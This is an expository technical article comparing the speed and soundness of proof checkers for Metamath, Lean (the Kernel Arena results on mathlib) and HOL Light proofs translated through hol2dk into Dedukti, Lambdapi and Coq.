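| metamath-knife | Rust | 0.64 s | 0.57 s | 0.57 s |
| mmj2 | Java | 3.13 s | 3.15 s | 7.08 s |
| metamath.exe | C | 3.93 s | 3.31 s | 3.31 s |
| checkmm | C++ | 7.74 s | 5.16 s | 5.16 s |
| checkmm, ported | TypeScript | 6.13 s | 5.98 s | 7.30 s |
| mmverify.py | Python | 19.73 s | 14.86 s | 14.86 s |

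David Wheeler, replying to Huch, counted 45,488 proofs in set.mm in June 2025. Metamath-knife averages about 13 microseconds per proof, including the time to read the file. Running one verifier in each of the project's five languages, one after another, would take about 27 seconds.

Between the two sets of runs, Bartlett improved the C++ verifier and replaced the container's operating system, Alpine Linux, with Ubuntu. Alpine has a smaller and slower version of the standard C library. The C++ verifier spent 1.2 of its 7.7 seconds inside the operating system under Alpine, compared with 0.03 seconds under Ubuntu. The Python verifier became 25% faster, although Bartlett mentions no change to its code.

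Hardware affects checking time more than library size does. Bruder (2025) reports in *Question about verifier speed* that metamath.exe took about 5 seconds to check the library. Four years earlier, when the library was smaller, it took 9.8 seconds on Carneiro's machine and 18 seconds on another user's.

### What the sub-second time covers

Metamath-knife's time in the table includes full verification because Bartlett ran it with `--verify`, which makes it check every proof. With no options, the program only parses the file, which is much quicker.

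Metamath-knife's speed doesn't come from running on several cores either, though Metamath's own page describes it as "the parallel Rust verifier" and reports that it checks set.mm in under a second. According to the program's README, *metamath knife*, the options `--jobs 4 --split` turn on multithreading, and Bartlett used neither. Wall-clock time and processor time are equal in the table, as expected when a single core is busy. Bartlett at first thought metamath.exe was the fastest single-threaded verifier. After Carneiro disagreed, Bartlett limited metamath-knife to one thread and saw no significant change.

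By contrast, mmj2 uses more than two seconds of processor time for each second of elapsed time. Carneiro said that its source code verifies proofs on one thread, and suggested that the Java runtime was using other cores to free memory. Metamath-knife is 5 times as fast as mmj2 by elapsed time and 12 times as fast by processor time.

None of the times includes checking definitions. In Metamath a definition is an extra axiom, so a badly formed one could make the library contradictory, and every verifier would still accept the proofs. Mmj2 can check that definitions have a safe form, and the project runs this check on every change, but Bartlett's command ran only mmj2's proof verification.

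A missing check can also make a verifier look fast. *Metamath verifier in Lean 4* (Carneiro, 2021) reports that the new program first took 10 to 12 seconds on set.mm, but it was checking the disjoint-variable conditions incorrectly. The correction added loops to the busiest part of the code, and the time rose to 17 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for metamath.exe on the same machine.

AI agents have since finished that program, as *AI-written Metamath verifier take II* (Goertzel, 2026) describes. In a first attempt in September 2025, agents wrote a verifier in Go. It passed the existing tests, but Matthew House read the code and found many omissions. For the second attempt, the agents wrote about 70 more tests from Metamath's specification, completed Carneiro's program and proved in Lean that it meets the specification. In May 2026 the program verified set.mm in about 42 seconds on Goertzel's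 machine.

### Why the times differ

The Python verifier took 26 times as long as metamath-knife in October, partly because the usual Python interpreter is slow. But language explains only some of the differences in speed between verifiers. Bruder's verifier needed 30 seconds, even though it is written in Rust, like metamath-knife. And until 2025, the TypeScript port of checkmm ran about twice as fast as the C++ original, although C++ programs are normally much faster.

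Bartlett, who wrote the port, traced that oddity to the way the two programs look up theorems. Schmidt wrote the original in 2010, before the C++ standard library included hash tables, and kept the theorems in a sorted tree. Finding one of 50,000 labels in such a tree takes about 16 string comparisons. TypeScript objects are hash tables, which calculate an entry's location from its name and usually find it at once. Changing the most important lookups to hash tables closed most of the gap. Moving to Ubuntu and making some smaller improvements then put the C++ version ahead.

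Profiling, which records where a program spends its time, confirmed the diagnosis. The original C++ program spent most of its time searching the tree and comparing strings. The new one spends its time mainly on copying, much of it during substitution, which no verifier for the ordinary format can avoid.

Once a verifier has located a theorem, fetching it from memory takes little time. Carneiro (2022), in *Lessons from Metamath*, estimated that in all but the most optimised verifiers, work such as substitution takes 20 to 100 times as long as loading a theorem into the processor's cache. He also measured how scattered the roughly 3.08 million references to earlier theorems are in set.mm's proofs. His score for each reference is low if a proof has recently cited the same theorem or one close to it in the file. The typical score was 11, compared with 18 when he shuffled the order of the theorems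 and 156 for references chosen at random. Most of the theorems a verifier needs are therefore probably already in the cache.

Handling text also takes a lot of time, because set.mm contains tens of millions of separate symbols and labels. When Bruder asked why the new verifier took 30 seconds, Carneiro suspected that it was creating too many small strings, a common fault that can slow a program greatly. Bruder replied that it created a string only for the result of each substitution. Bruder didn't find the cause, but got the time below 4 seconds by splitting the work between threads.

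The best evidence on metamath-knife's speed comes from smm3, the 2016 program on which it is based. In *Yet another new proof verifier*, O'Rear (2016) counted the machine instructions that smm3 and metamath.exe executed on the same file. Smm3 executed 5.8 billion and metamath.exe 24.7 billion. On one thread, they took 1.24 and 4.81 seconds respectively. The two programs therefore executed instructions at a similar rate, and smm3 was faster because it executed fewer of them.

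O'Rear found little room to speed up the checking itself. Its speed depended mostly on how well the processor predicted the outcome of each "if" in the program, and everything O'Rear tried that added more cases made it slower. He also devised an algorithm that avoids the exponential growth of formulas described in the previous section. It was faster than ordinary strings only when a single step reached about a million symbols, and it did not help with set.mm.

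Multithreading made smm3 modestly faster. On O'Rear's two-core MacBook Air, four threads cut the time from 1.24 to 0.73 seconds. One obstacle was Megill's mathbox, which the program treated as a single large piece at the end of the file, so three threads usually finished early and waited for the fourth. A week later, after O'Rear had made the program start with the largest pieces and improved other parts, it took 0.49 seconds with four threads and 1.01 with one.

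Smm3 can also stay open while an author works and recheck only what a change affects. Rechecking a small change took under 100 milliseconds, most of it spent rereading the file. The minimum fell to 18 milliseconds when O'Rear split set.mm into one file per section so that smm3 could skip unchanged sections.

### From 0.7 seconds to 195 milliseconds

The table below puts the fastest results in order, with metamath.exe for comparison. The library grew throughout this period.

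| Date | Verifier | Time | Threads | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2016 | metamath.exe | 4.81 s | 1 | MacBook Air, 1.6 GHz Intel i5 |
| 18 June 2016 | smm3 | 0.73 s | 4 | the same |
| 25 June 2016 | smm3 | 0.49 s | 4 | the same |
| 2019 | smm3 | 0.93 s | 1 | 3.9 GHz Intel i7 |
| 2019 | Metamath Zero, on a translation | 0.195 s | 1 | 3.9 GHz Intel i7 |
| October 2025 | metamath-knife | 0.57 s | 1 | Docker, processor not named |

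The two results from 2019 suggest that Metamath Zero is nearly five times as fast as smm3. Carneiro warned that this is not a fair comparison, because the translation adds information to set.mm and rearranges it to make checking faster, though he added that "in a sense that's the point."

The 195 milliseconds exclude the translator's work, which includes looking up names and working out the conclusion of each step. Smm3 has to do both on every run. In a breakdown of a 457-millisecond smm3 run that O'Rear posted in 2016, parsing and checking names and scopes took 235 milliseconds, and verifying the proofs took 222. If the proportions were similar in 2019, avoiding text processing accounts for a factor of about 2 in the fivefold gain, and faster proof steps account for the remaining factor of about 2.5.

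A successful run shows that the translated theorems follow from the translated axioms, but a sceptic who cares about set.mm itself must still confirm that the translated statements mean the same as the originals. The translator left Metamath's definitions as axioms, so this run did not check them either.

### Four to five orders of magnitude

Carneiro also compared the 195 milliseconds with the time needed to compile the standard libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean, which was over an hour and sometimes much more. He put the difference at four to five orders of magnitude (one hour is about 18,000 times as long as 195 milliseconds). He called this comparison unfair too, but thought such a large gap showed that a system's architecture matters.

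The comparison is between a recheck of set.mm and full rebuilds, which include the search for proofs. People and programs had already done that search for set.mm over many years.

Carneiro's own figures suggest that rebuilding a proof takes about two orders of magnitude longer than rechecking it, which would account for roughly half of the gap he reported, measured in orders of magnitude. By the times in the previous section, compiling his arithmetic library took about 150 times as long as verifying it. He also discussed the compiler CakeML, whose proof of correctness takes about 14 hours to run in the prover HOL4. He expected his tools to beat that time by three to five orders of magnitude, or by five to seven if one counts only the verification of the finished proof.

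Metamath Zero's binary format accounts for less than a factor of ten in speed, since smm3 checked the original text in 0.93 seconds. After dividing out both factors, the other systems are still 25 to 140 times slower. Differences in logic, tactics, hardware and library contents all contribute to the remaining gap, and Carneiro's comparison cannot separate them.

The gap is much smaller when both times are for rechecks. In Lean's Kernel Arena in late November 2026, nano-lean took 63 seconds to check mathlib, about 110 times as long as metamath-knife took for set.mm. Mathlib has about six times as many theorems, and the machines were different, so this ratio is only a rough guide to how much Lean's design slows checking.

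The original comparison is fairer to Isabelle users than Carneiro's warning suggests. Without stored proofs, anyone who wanted to verify Isabelle's library again in 2019 would normally have had to rebuild it, which took an hour or more.

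## Lean: many checkers timed on mathlib

The 63-second time for nano-lean on mathlib comes from Lean's Kernel Arena, a public site that runs every submitted checker on the same export files. Joachim Breitner announced the site in January 2026. A month later, he wrote on Lean's forum that it had five checkers, three of which covered all of Lean's logic. By late November it listed 36, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and x86-64 assembly, though a few are builds of the same program. In January the external checker nanoda was almost twice as fast as Lean's official checker on mathlib, and by November nano-lean was 32 times as fast.

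### How the Arena tests and times a checker

The suite has 150 valid proofs that a checker should accept and 97 invalid ones that it should reject. Of these 247 tests, 141 form a tutorial in which each small file tests one feature of Lean's logic. Another 46 measure speed on proofs that are awkward to check, and nine are large exports such as mathlib. The remaining 51 are small tests of particular faults and features. The Arena also has 30 corner cases with no expected answer.

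A checker may decline a test, and crashes and timeouts count as declining. The Arena ranks checkers first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject, and then by their time on mathlib. Rpylean has the fifth-best time but ranks 33rd because it accepts four invalid proofs. Declining tests lowers a checker's rank much less. Evmlean, a checker written in Solidity (a language for Ethereum blockchain programs), declines 55 of the 247 tests, including mathlib, but ranks ten places above Rpylean.

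The Arena calculates its times by counting the machine instructions that a checker executes and dividing by a fixed rate of 6 billion a second. The official checker's 33.7 minutes represent about 12.1 trillion instructions, and nano-lean's 63 seconds represent 378 billion. Counting instructions makes results comparable across machines but leaves out time spent waiting for memory, which could be substantial for programs that hold gigabytes of expressions. The rate is reasonable, since O'Rear's two Metamath verifiers ran at about 5 billion instructions a second on a 2016 laptop. Still, the earlier ratio of 110 between nano-lean on mathlib and metamath-knife on set.mm compares a calculated time with a measured one.

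The count also adds up the work of all threads. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page, nanoda runs there on four threads. If they shared the work perfectly, a user could wait as little as a quarter of its listed time.

Checkers, tests and Lean versions change between rounds, and the Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* page warns against comparing results across rounds. Unless dated otherwise, the figures below come from the round in progress in late November 2026.

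### What an export file contains

Mathlib's export file contains its definitions, statements and proof objects. It has 112.1 million lines and takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or about 53 bytes a line. Each line is a record in JSON, a common text format for data. James Hanson explained on Lean's forum that every node of every expression has its own record, and that records refer to one another by number.

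The `sandwich` proof from the first section contains the expression `@And.intro B A b a`. Lean applies a function to one argument at a time, so this expression needs nine records, which are given here in words instead of JSON.

```
1  constant And.intro
2  variable 2            (this is B)
3  apply 1 to 2
4  variable 3            (this is A)
5  apply 3 to 4
6  variable 0            (this is b)
7  apply 5 to 6
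8  variable 1            (this is a)
9  apply 7 to 8
```

A variable's number is its position counting outwards from the innermost one in scope, starting from 0. The proof introduces A, B, a and b in that order, so b is variable 0 and A is variable 3. Logicians call these numbers de Bruijn indices. The proof takes 21 records and the statement another six, plus some for the names. Without sharing, the proof alone would take 29.

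Hanson's example was `Nat.add_succ`, which states that n + (m + 1) equals (n + m) + 1 and whose proof is `rfl`. Its export is 572 lines long. Henrik Böving pointed out in reply that those lines include every earlier declaration the theorem depends on, such as the definitions of the natural numbers and of addition. A large library needs each of these only once, so dependencies matter much less for mathlib than for a single theorem.

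Mathlib's export file is so large mainly because elaboration adds the details that authors omit and the format puts each piece on a separate line. The export has about 48 lines for each of mathlib's 2.358 million lines of source. Even if every source line were 100 characters long, the source would take only 236 megabytes, one twenty-fifth of the export's size.

### Results on mathlib

The table lists 14 of the 25 checkers that accept the Lean Kernel Arena's mathlib file. "Declined" combines valid and invalid tests.

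| Checker | Language | Time on mathlib | Memory | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs rejected (of 150) | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | Rust | 63.0 s | 5.0 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| gruszka | Rust | 77.2 s | 2.7 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| mathgraph | Rust | 87.4 s | 4.6 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sokonanoda | Rust | 87.9 s | 5.0 GB | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| rpylean | RPython | 96.3 s | 4.4 GB | 4 | 0 | 2 |
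| pestka | Aver | 4.15 min | 3.5 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| kefir | Rust | 5.68 min | 2.5 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoclo | Rust | 8.37 min | 7.4 GB | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| con-ron | Rust | 9.55 min | 4.2 GB | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| nanobruijn | Rust | 13.1 min | 6.8 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| nanoda | Rust | 16.0 min | 5.9 GB | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| official, nightly build | C++ | 27.3 min | 9.9 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| official, v4.35.0 | C++ | 33.7 min | 9.9 GB | 0 | 0 | 0 |
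| lean4lean | Lean | 40.3 min | 9.9 GB | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Nineteen of the 25 are faster than the official release, including the official developers' nightly build of 14 November, which takes 19% less time. The slowest to finish is tenet-hs, a Haskell program, which takes 53.5 minutes. Eleven checkers do not accept mathlib. Most decline it, crash or run out of time, and two reject it outright.

Faster checkers do not always use less memory. Gruszka takes 14 seconds (23%) longer than nano-lean but uses only about half the memory, 2.7 gigabytes. For a user who wants to run a second checker on an ordinary laptop, the lower memory use may matter more than the extra time. Gruszka and kefir each use an amount of memory less than half the size of the file they read, so neither can be keeping the whole text in memory.

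The official checker processes 2.9 megabytes of mathlib's export file per second, and nano-lean processes 94. Dividing each checker's total time by Rothgang's August count of 285,000 theorems gives an average of 7.1 milliseconds per theorem for the official checker and 0.22 for nano-lean. Counting the 135,000 definitions as well, the averages per declaration are 4.8 and 0.15 milliseconds. The true averages are probably a little lower, since the file also contains the parts of Lean's own library that mathlib uses. Metamath-knife's average of 13 microseconds per proof is still only about a seventeenth of nano-lean's average per theorem, though theorems in mathlib and set.mm may contain very different amounts of mathematics.

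### Whether the gain holds on other libraries

The gain is of the same order on the other large files, though smaller on Lean's core libraries. Init is the core of Lean, std is its standard library and cslib is a computer-science library. The figures for std come from the Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "std"* page. For the other files except mathlib, nano-lean's times are calculated from its listed gain.

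| Export file | Size | Official | nano-lean | Gain | Official, MB per second | nano-lean, MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| init | 332 MB | 66.9 s | 3.9 s | 17 | 5.0 | 84 |
| std | 557 MB | 1.85 min | 6.33 s | 18 | 5.0 | 88 |
| cslib | 2.3 GB | 9.43 min | 23 s | 25 | 4.1 | 102 |
| mathlib | 5.9 GB | 33.7 min | 63.0 s | 32 | 2.9 | 94 |
| navier-stokes-euler | 1.5 GB | 11.2 min | 16 s | 41 | 2.2 | 91 |
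| reachability | 18 MB | 23.5 s | 1.8 s | 13 | 0.8 | 10 |

On the first five files, nano-lean's speed in megabytes per second hardly varies, while the official checker's varies by a factor of more than two. So nano-lean's speedup is largest where the official checker is slowest per byte. For ordinary libraries, nano-lean's running time is close to proportional to file length, much like a Metamath verifier's. The reachability file is an exception. It is small but takes both checkers a long time, presumably because its proofs require a lot of conversion checking.

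Core declarations are also faster to check than mathlib's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* page gives a count of 54,475 declarations for init, so the official checker averages 1.2 milliseconds per declaration, about a quarter of the mathlib average.

Nano-lean's memory savings do not extend to small libraries. On std it uses 1.2 gigabytes, 26% more than the official checker, while gruszka uses 44% less than the official one.

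### Where the speed comes from

The choice of programming language explains little of the 32-fold spread in checking times. Rpylean is written in RPython, a restricted form of Python that compiles to machine code, and is 21 times as fast as the official C++ program. Con-agua is written in x86-64 assembly, the lowest level at which people normally write programs, and takes 10.9 minutes. Two checkers appear in the Arena both as ordinary programs and in WebAssembly, a portable instruction format that browsers can run. WebAssembly lengthens kefir's time from 5.68 to 7.62 minutes and pestka's from 4.15 to 19.2 minutes, so even pestka slows by a factor of only 4.6, well short of 32.

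Nanoda has the best-documented design. Bailey (2024) announced the Lean 4 version in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, supported this version. Since June 2025, an automatic job has run Nanoda on each new tagged version of mathlib. When Hanson asked in January 2026 why Nanoda was so much faster than the official kernel, Bailey replied on Lean's forum that it only has to do one task, so it can use simpler data structures and memory management.

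*Arena allocation for ITPs* (Chris B, 2020) describes one such simplification, in which a Rust version of the kernel was rewritten to use memory arenas, large blocks that a program fills piece by piece and frees all at once. The earlier version used reference counting, which tracks how many other expressions point to each expression. The rewrite was three to four times as fast as the other checkers of the time and used less memory.

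Bailey's second, more tentative explanation in the January discussion was about caching, or saving results the checker may need again. To look inside a function such as `fun x => x + 0`, a kernel usually replaces x with a fresh free variable. If every fresh variable has a unique identifier, two visits to the same function produce different expressions, and the checker can't reuse a result saved on the first visit. Nanoda instead numbers the variable by its nesting depth, so the second visit produces the same expression and the checker can reuse the saved result.

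Two experimental programs built on nanoda test further ideas. A Lean kernel normally works out what two proofs prove and checks that the propositions match before it treats the proofs as equal. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* page describes a way to avoid this work. Suppose the kernel is comparing f(a, h, b) with f(a′, h′, b′), where h and h′ are proofs and both expressions are already known to be well formed. Once a matches a′ and b matches b′, h and h′ must prove the same proposition, so the kernel can skip them. At an earlier stage of the Arena, sonanoda took 41% less time than the official checker on the file cedar.

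The other program, nanobruijn, is a modified version of nanoda. Anthropic's model Claude made all the changes, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* page. Nanobruijn keeps de Bruijn indices throughout and never creates fresh variables. Because these indices depend on position, moving an expression that contains variable 2 inside one more `fun` changes the index to 3, which would normally require copying the expression. Nanobruijn instead stores a pointer to the original and the instruction "add one". Expressions that differ only by such a shift share one copy, and a result saved at one depth of nesting can be reused at another.

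Despite all this, nanobruijn takes 13.1 minutes on mathlib, only 18% less than nanoda, and uses more memory. On std it is slightly slower. The two checkers differ far more on individual performance tests. Nanobruijn is about 130 times as fast as nanoda on app-lam, but takes about 40 times as long on shift-cascade, which, judging by its name, tests the operation that nanobruijn postpones.

The performance tests also give some idea of what sets the leading checkers apart, but start-up time distorts the comparison on short tests. The official checker takes 32 milliseconds even on a 1.3-kilobyte file, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* page, whereas nanoda takes half a millisecond. The official checker finishes 16 of the 46 performance tests in under 65 milliseconds, and at least half of that time is start-up. A 50-fold gain on such a test is therefore weak evidence of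 faster proof checking.

Nano-lean is faster than the official checker on all 46 tests. On the 24 that take the official checker a second or more, the median speedup is about 16-fold, and the range is from less than twofold to 11,318-fold. The largest speedup is on proj-applied-struct, which takes Nano-lean about a millisecond and the official checker 14 seconds. Nano-lean must be skipping nearly all of the official checker's steps on that test, because executing the same steps more efficiently could not produce so large a speedup. It probably tries a quick comparison before a slow computation.

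However, such shortcuts are not the main reason for the times on mathlib. In the test ite-taken-branch (`ite` is Lean's if-then-else), a checker presumably needs to evaluate only the branch the condition selects. For four checkers, the gains on this test are only weakly related to the gains on mathlib.

| Checker | Gain on ite-taken-branch | Gain on short-circuit-and | Gain on mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|
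| nano-lean | 488 | 449 | 32 |
| mathgraph | 6.7 | 6.6 | 23 |
| pestka | 150 | 134 | 8.1 |
| kefir | 158 | 158 | 5.9 |

Mathgraph is 23 times as fast as the official checker on mathlib despite gaining little on either performance test, while kefir gains a great deal on both tests but is only six times as fast on mathlib. A library consists mostly of proofs that its contributors' kernel could check without trouble, so the rare proofs that take extremely long to check add little to the total time, and most of the speedup must come from ordinary proofs. Nano-lean executes about 3,400 instructions for each line of mathlib's export, compared with about 108,000 for the official checker. Better caching, more sharing and a more compact memory layout could all produce that reduction, but whole-library timings don't show how much each contributes.

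The other end of the table shows that caching is essential. Mini, a deliberately naive checker by Breitner, runs out of time on an 11-kilobyte test called repeated-subproblem, which nano-lean accepts in 0.6 milliseconds.

No checker has combined all the shortcuts. On unfold-before-literal, gruszka is 2,768 times as fast as the official checker, while nano-lean is 5.5 times as fast. On gf3-matrix-product, nano-lean is a little over twice as fast as the official checker, but gruszka is a third slower. A machine-written proof could easily contain a kind of slow computation that is rare in mathlib, so a checker's time on mathlib is a poor guide to its worst case.

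### Rejecting can cost more than accepting

Several performance tests pair a valid proof with an invalid one in a file of nearly the same size. A gate will receive many wrong proofs, so a checker's time on the invalid proof matters as much as its time on the valid one.

| Test pair | Checker | Accepts the valid proof in | Rejects the invalid proof in |
|---|---|---|---|
| proj-applied-struct | official | 14.0 s | 4.88 s |
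| proj-applied-struct | nano-lean | 1.2 ms | 0.87 s |
| short-circuit-and | official | 17.5 s | 6.18 s |
| short-circuit-and | nano-lean | 39 ms | 0.5 s |
| ite-taken-branch | official | 19.4 s | 6.77 s |
| ite-taken-branch | rpylean | 48.5 ms | 27.6 s |

On these tests, the official checker rejects about three times as fast as it accepts. Nano-lean takes 13 to 700 times as long to reject as to accept, and rpylean almost 600 times as long, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* page. A likely reason for the slower rejections is that a checker can stop as soon as one method shows that two expressions are equal. To conclude that they differ, it has to try the remaining methods, including the slow ones that its shortcuts had avoided.

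This does not happen in every pair. In loop-unfolded-once, nano-lean takes about 40 milliseconds either way, while the official checker slows down from half a second to 14 seconds. Still, a user who bases a gate's time limit on its record with valid proofs could find that wrong proofs use up the limit.

### Correctness beside speed

The evidence that a checker is sound comes from the suite's 97 invalid proofs, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept none of them. Accepting mathlib is not evidence of soundness, because a program that accepted every file without reading it would also pass all 150 valid tests. Eleven checkers, including nano-lean, gruszka, mathgraph and both versions of the official checker, answer all 247 tests correctly. The fastest checkers therefore do not gain their speed by skipping any check that the suite covers.

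Two of the four invalid proofs that rpylean accepts, inductive-forged-all and nested-rec-hijack, appear to involve tampering with the definitions of inductive types. Forgery is possible because an export file contains some facts that Lean has already computed, such as whether a type allows a particular shortcut in conversion. A checker that copies these facts from the file could be relying on ones that the file's writer has changed. Kiota, a Rust checker, derives two kinds of these facts itself, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* page. It takes 36.8 minutes on mathlib, 10% longer than the official checker. Guarding against forgery need not make a checker slow, though, since nano-lean also rejects the two tests in which the file gives false information about the conversion shortcut.

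The fastest checker, nano-lean, does not implement quite the same logic as the official one. On eleven of the 30 corner cases, it accepts a proof that the official checker rejects, and on two more it accepts a proof on which the official checker runs out of time. Nobody knows of a way to prove a falsehood with any of these, and either answer counts as acceptable in the Arena. The underlying difficulty is that external checkers have no clear specification, as Breitner wrote on Lean's forum in February 2026. It was then an open question whether a checker should copy every quirk of the official kernel.

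An early example was a declaration labelled as a theorem whose statement was not a proposition. Nanoda accepted it, but the official checker did not. Hanson and Breitner agreed that it posed no danger to soundness, but Bailey still added the missing check to Nanoda.

A perfect score on 97 tests is limited evidence, because anyone can download all but the largest files in the suite and correct a checker until it passes. The tests detect only mistakes that somebody has already thought of. The suite has also kept growing. It had only 49 invalid proofs when the Arena listed sonanoda, so a perfect score then ruled out about half as many mistakes. By February, writing new tests had already exposed faults in two external checkers. That month, Breitner offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in mini, reasoning that every hole meant a missing test.

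Agreement between checkers adds less confidence when they derive from the same code. Nanobruijn and sonanoda inherit most of their code from nanoda. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* page warns that lean4lean, part of a project to verify Lean's logic, derives directly from the C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. A mistake in the original code could carry over to every checker derived from it, and running more of those checkers would not expose it.

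The Arena also doesn't test anything that happens before the export. Breitner called it a "walled garden" where the only question is whether a given file contains a good proof. If someone swaps a hard theorem for an easy one and exports a correct proof of the easy one, all 36 checkers should accept the file. In the same discussion, Jason Rute asked for a companion site that would test defences against other tricks, such as adding axioms, manipulating Lean's environment or removing the theorem the author was supposed to prove.

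## The same proofs recorded and checked in another system

Every program in the Lean Kernel Arena reads Lean proofs, so the Arena's results cannot show whether Lean's design makes checking slower than HOL Light's or Isabelle's. That comparison requires the same mathematics in each system. Translators come closest to providing this by rewriting one system's finished proofs in another system's language, so that the second system can check them. The best-documented translator is hol2dk, which Blanqui wrote to translate HOL Light proofs into Dedukti, Lambdapi and Coq. A related tool exports proofs from Isabelle/HOL. HOL Light and Isabelle normally keep no proof objects, so they must be made to record their inferences before their proofs can be translated.

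### Recording HOL Light's base library

Blanqui adapted ProofTrace, a 2019 tool by Stanislas Polu for machine-learning experiments, to number HOL Light theorems in the order the kernel creates them. At each step, the modified kernel writes the new theorem to disk, along with the rule that produced it and the numbers of the theorems the rule used. Later steps can refer to an earlier result by its number instead of repeating its derivation. Recording needs almost no extra memory because the records go straight to disk.

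The table follows the base library, `hol.ml`, on the machine described in the first section (an Intel i9-13950HX with 64 gigabytes of memory).

| Stage | Steps | Size on disk | Time to load the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recording | none kept | none | 1 min 14 s |
| Every kernel call recorded | 14.3 million | 5.5 GB | 2 min 9 s |
| Common derived rules recorded as one step | 8.5 million | 3 GB | 1 min 44 s |
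| Detours and unused steps removed | 3.4 million | not given | done afterwards |

Recording every call lengthens loading by 74%, a modest increase for a complete proof. The bigger problem is the size of the recording, which averages about 5,000 steps for each of the library's 2,834 named theorems, at 385 bytes a step. The theorem statement in each record probably takes up much of that space.

The first reduction comes from recording as single steps some operations that need several kernel calls in HOL Light, such as joining two theorems with "and" or renaming a bound variable. Blanqui's change removed 40% of the steps, half of them through the change to renaming. The receiving systems treat expressions that differ only in the names of bound variables as identical, so renaming needs no proof there. The other combined steps do need one, so Blanqui proved the corresponding rules in Coq by hand.

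The next reduction replaces roundabout sequences of proof steps with shorter ones. Hol2dk looks for eight patterns of this kind. For example, HOL Light sometimes proves s(u) = s(u) by proving s = s and u = u with `REFL` and combining them with `MK_COMB`, although one use of `REFL` on s(u) gives the same result. Other proofs reverse an equation twice, or join p and q with "and" only to extract p again.

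Finally, hol2dk discards steps that no theorem depends on, which come from failed tactics or become redundant once the detours are gone. Removing detours and unused steps cuts the 8.5 million steps by 60%.

Most of the remaining steps replace equals with equals. The undated documentation of a later version of hol2dk, *Export HOL-Light proofs to Dedukti, Lambdapi and Rocq*, lists how often each rule occurs in the simplified library. `MK_COMB` makes up 20% of the steps, substitution for variables 17%, `REFL` 16% and `TRANS` 9%. These four rules, the same ones used in the hand derivation of 2 + 2 = 4 given earlier, account for 62% of the steps.

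### The same proofs in 233 megabytes or 9.9 gigabytes

In HOL Light, many theorems can share one copy of an expression in memory. A text file repeats the expression each time it is used unless the translator restores the sharing. Hol2dk does this by naming types and expressions that recur. For example, it can define an abbreviation for "list of A" once, with A as a parameter, and use it for lists of any type. Abbreviations for expressions take up 570 megabytes of the 1.3-gigabyte Dedukti version of `hol.ml`, or 44% of the file.

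Sharing is harder when an expression contains a bound variable, because the variable has meaning only inside the function that binds it. Blanqui describes hol2dk's method as a compromise that is simple to program but does not find the best possible sharing.

The size of a translated proof depends heavily on the format. HOL Import, which Cezary Kaliszyk and Alexander Krauss developed in 2013, translates HOL Light proofs into Isabelle. Blanqui ran HOL Import and Hol2dk on Logic, a HOL Light library about the theory of first-order logic. HOL Import took 14 minutes 14 seconds and produced a 233-megabyte file, while Hol2dk took 12 minutes 17 seconds and produced 9.9 gigabytes, about 42 times as much.

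Both files record HOL Light proofs of the same theorems. HOL Import uses a compact text format and shares expressions as far as a cache of limited size allows, whereas hol2dk writes out the values HOL Light holds in memory. HOL Import also has an easier task, since HOL Light and Isabelle have nearly the same logic and it can pass each step directly to Isabelle's kernel. A change of format can alter a recorded proof's size more than tenfold, so size in bytes is weak evidence about the logic the proof comes from.

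### Dedukti and the cost of reading proofs back

Dedukti is a minimal checker that, like Metamath, has almost no logic built in. It provides functions, types that can depend on values, and rewrite rules that the user supplies. A file first declares a logic and then gives proofs in it. For HOL Light's logic, hol2dk reuses an encoding that Assaf and Burel (2015) describe in *Translating HOL to Dedukti*. Each rule becomes a constant whose type specifies what the rule does:

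```
REFL      from an expression t,            a proof of  t = t
MK_COMB   from proofs of s = t and u = v,  a proof of  s(u) = t(v)
EQ_MP     from proofs of p = q and p,      a proof of  q
```

A HOL Light proof becomes an expression made of these constants. Dedukti checks the proof by computing the expression's type and comparing it with the theorem, much as Lean's kernel does.

The translation to Dedukti replaces some of HOL Light's proof steps with conversion, where the checker computes whether two terms are equal. Dedukti treats a function applied to an argument as equal to the result, so `BETA` translates to `REFL`. To substitute 2 for x in a theorem, the translated proof makes the theorem a function of x and applies it to 2. A rewrite rule makes a proof of "p implies q" the same as a function from proofs of p to proofs of q. These choices shorten the file but give the checker more to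 compute.

Lambdapi implements the same logic as Dedukti and adds features for writing proofs by hand. The table gives the time each system takes for `hol.ml`. The processor is the same throughout, but the machine used for the Coq 8.20 result had 128 gigabytes of memory instead of 64.

| Program | Input | Parallel jobs | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light, running its own scripts | source files | 1 | 1 min 14 s |
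| Dedukti | 1.3 GB | 1 | 4 min 11 s |
| Lambdapi | 1.1 GB | 16 | 51 min 10 s |
| Coq, 2024 paper | 1.1 GB | 16 | 31 min 35 s |
| Coq 8.20 | 1 GB | 32 | 10 min 23 s |

Dedukti takes over three times as long to recheck the finished proofs as HOL Light takes to find them again. This is the reverse of Carneiro's result for Metamath Zero, where verifying a library was far quicker than compiling it. So there is no standard ratio of rebuilding time to rechecking time. Running the scripts can be quicker than reading the proofs from a file if the scripts do little searching and the kernel is fast.

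HOL Light makes at least 190,000 kernel calls a second during loading, while Dedukti checks about 13,500 recorded steps a second. The true gap is smaller than this, because some recorded steps stand for several kernel calls. HOL Light's kernel still has an advantage because its inputs are already in memory, with a type attached to every variable and constant, while Dedukti has to parse 1.3 gigabytes of text and work out the types of the expressions in it.

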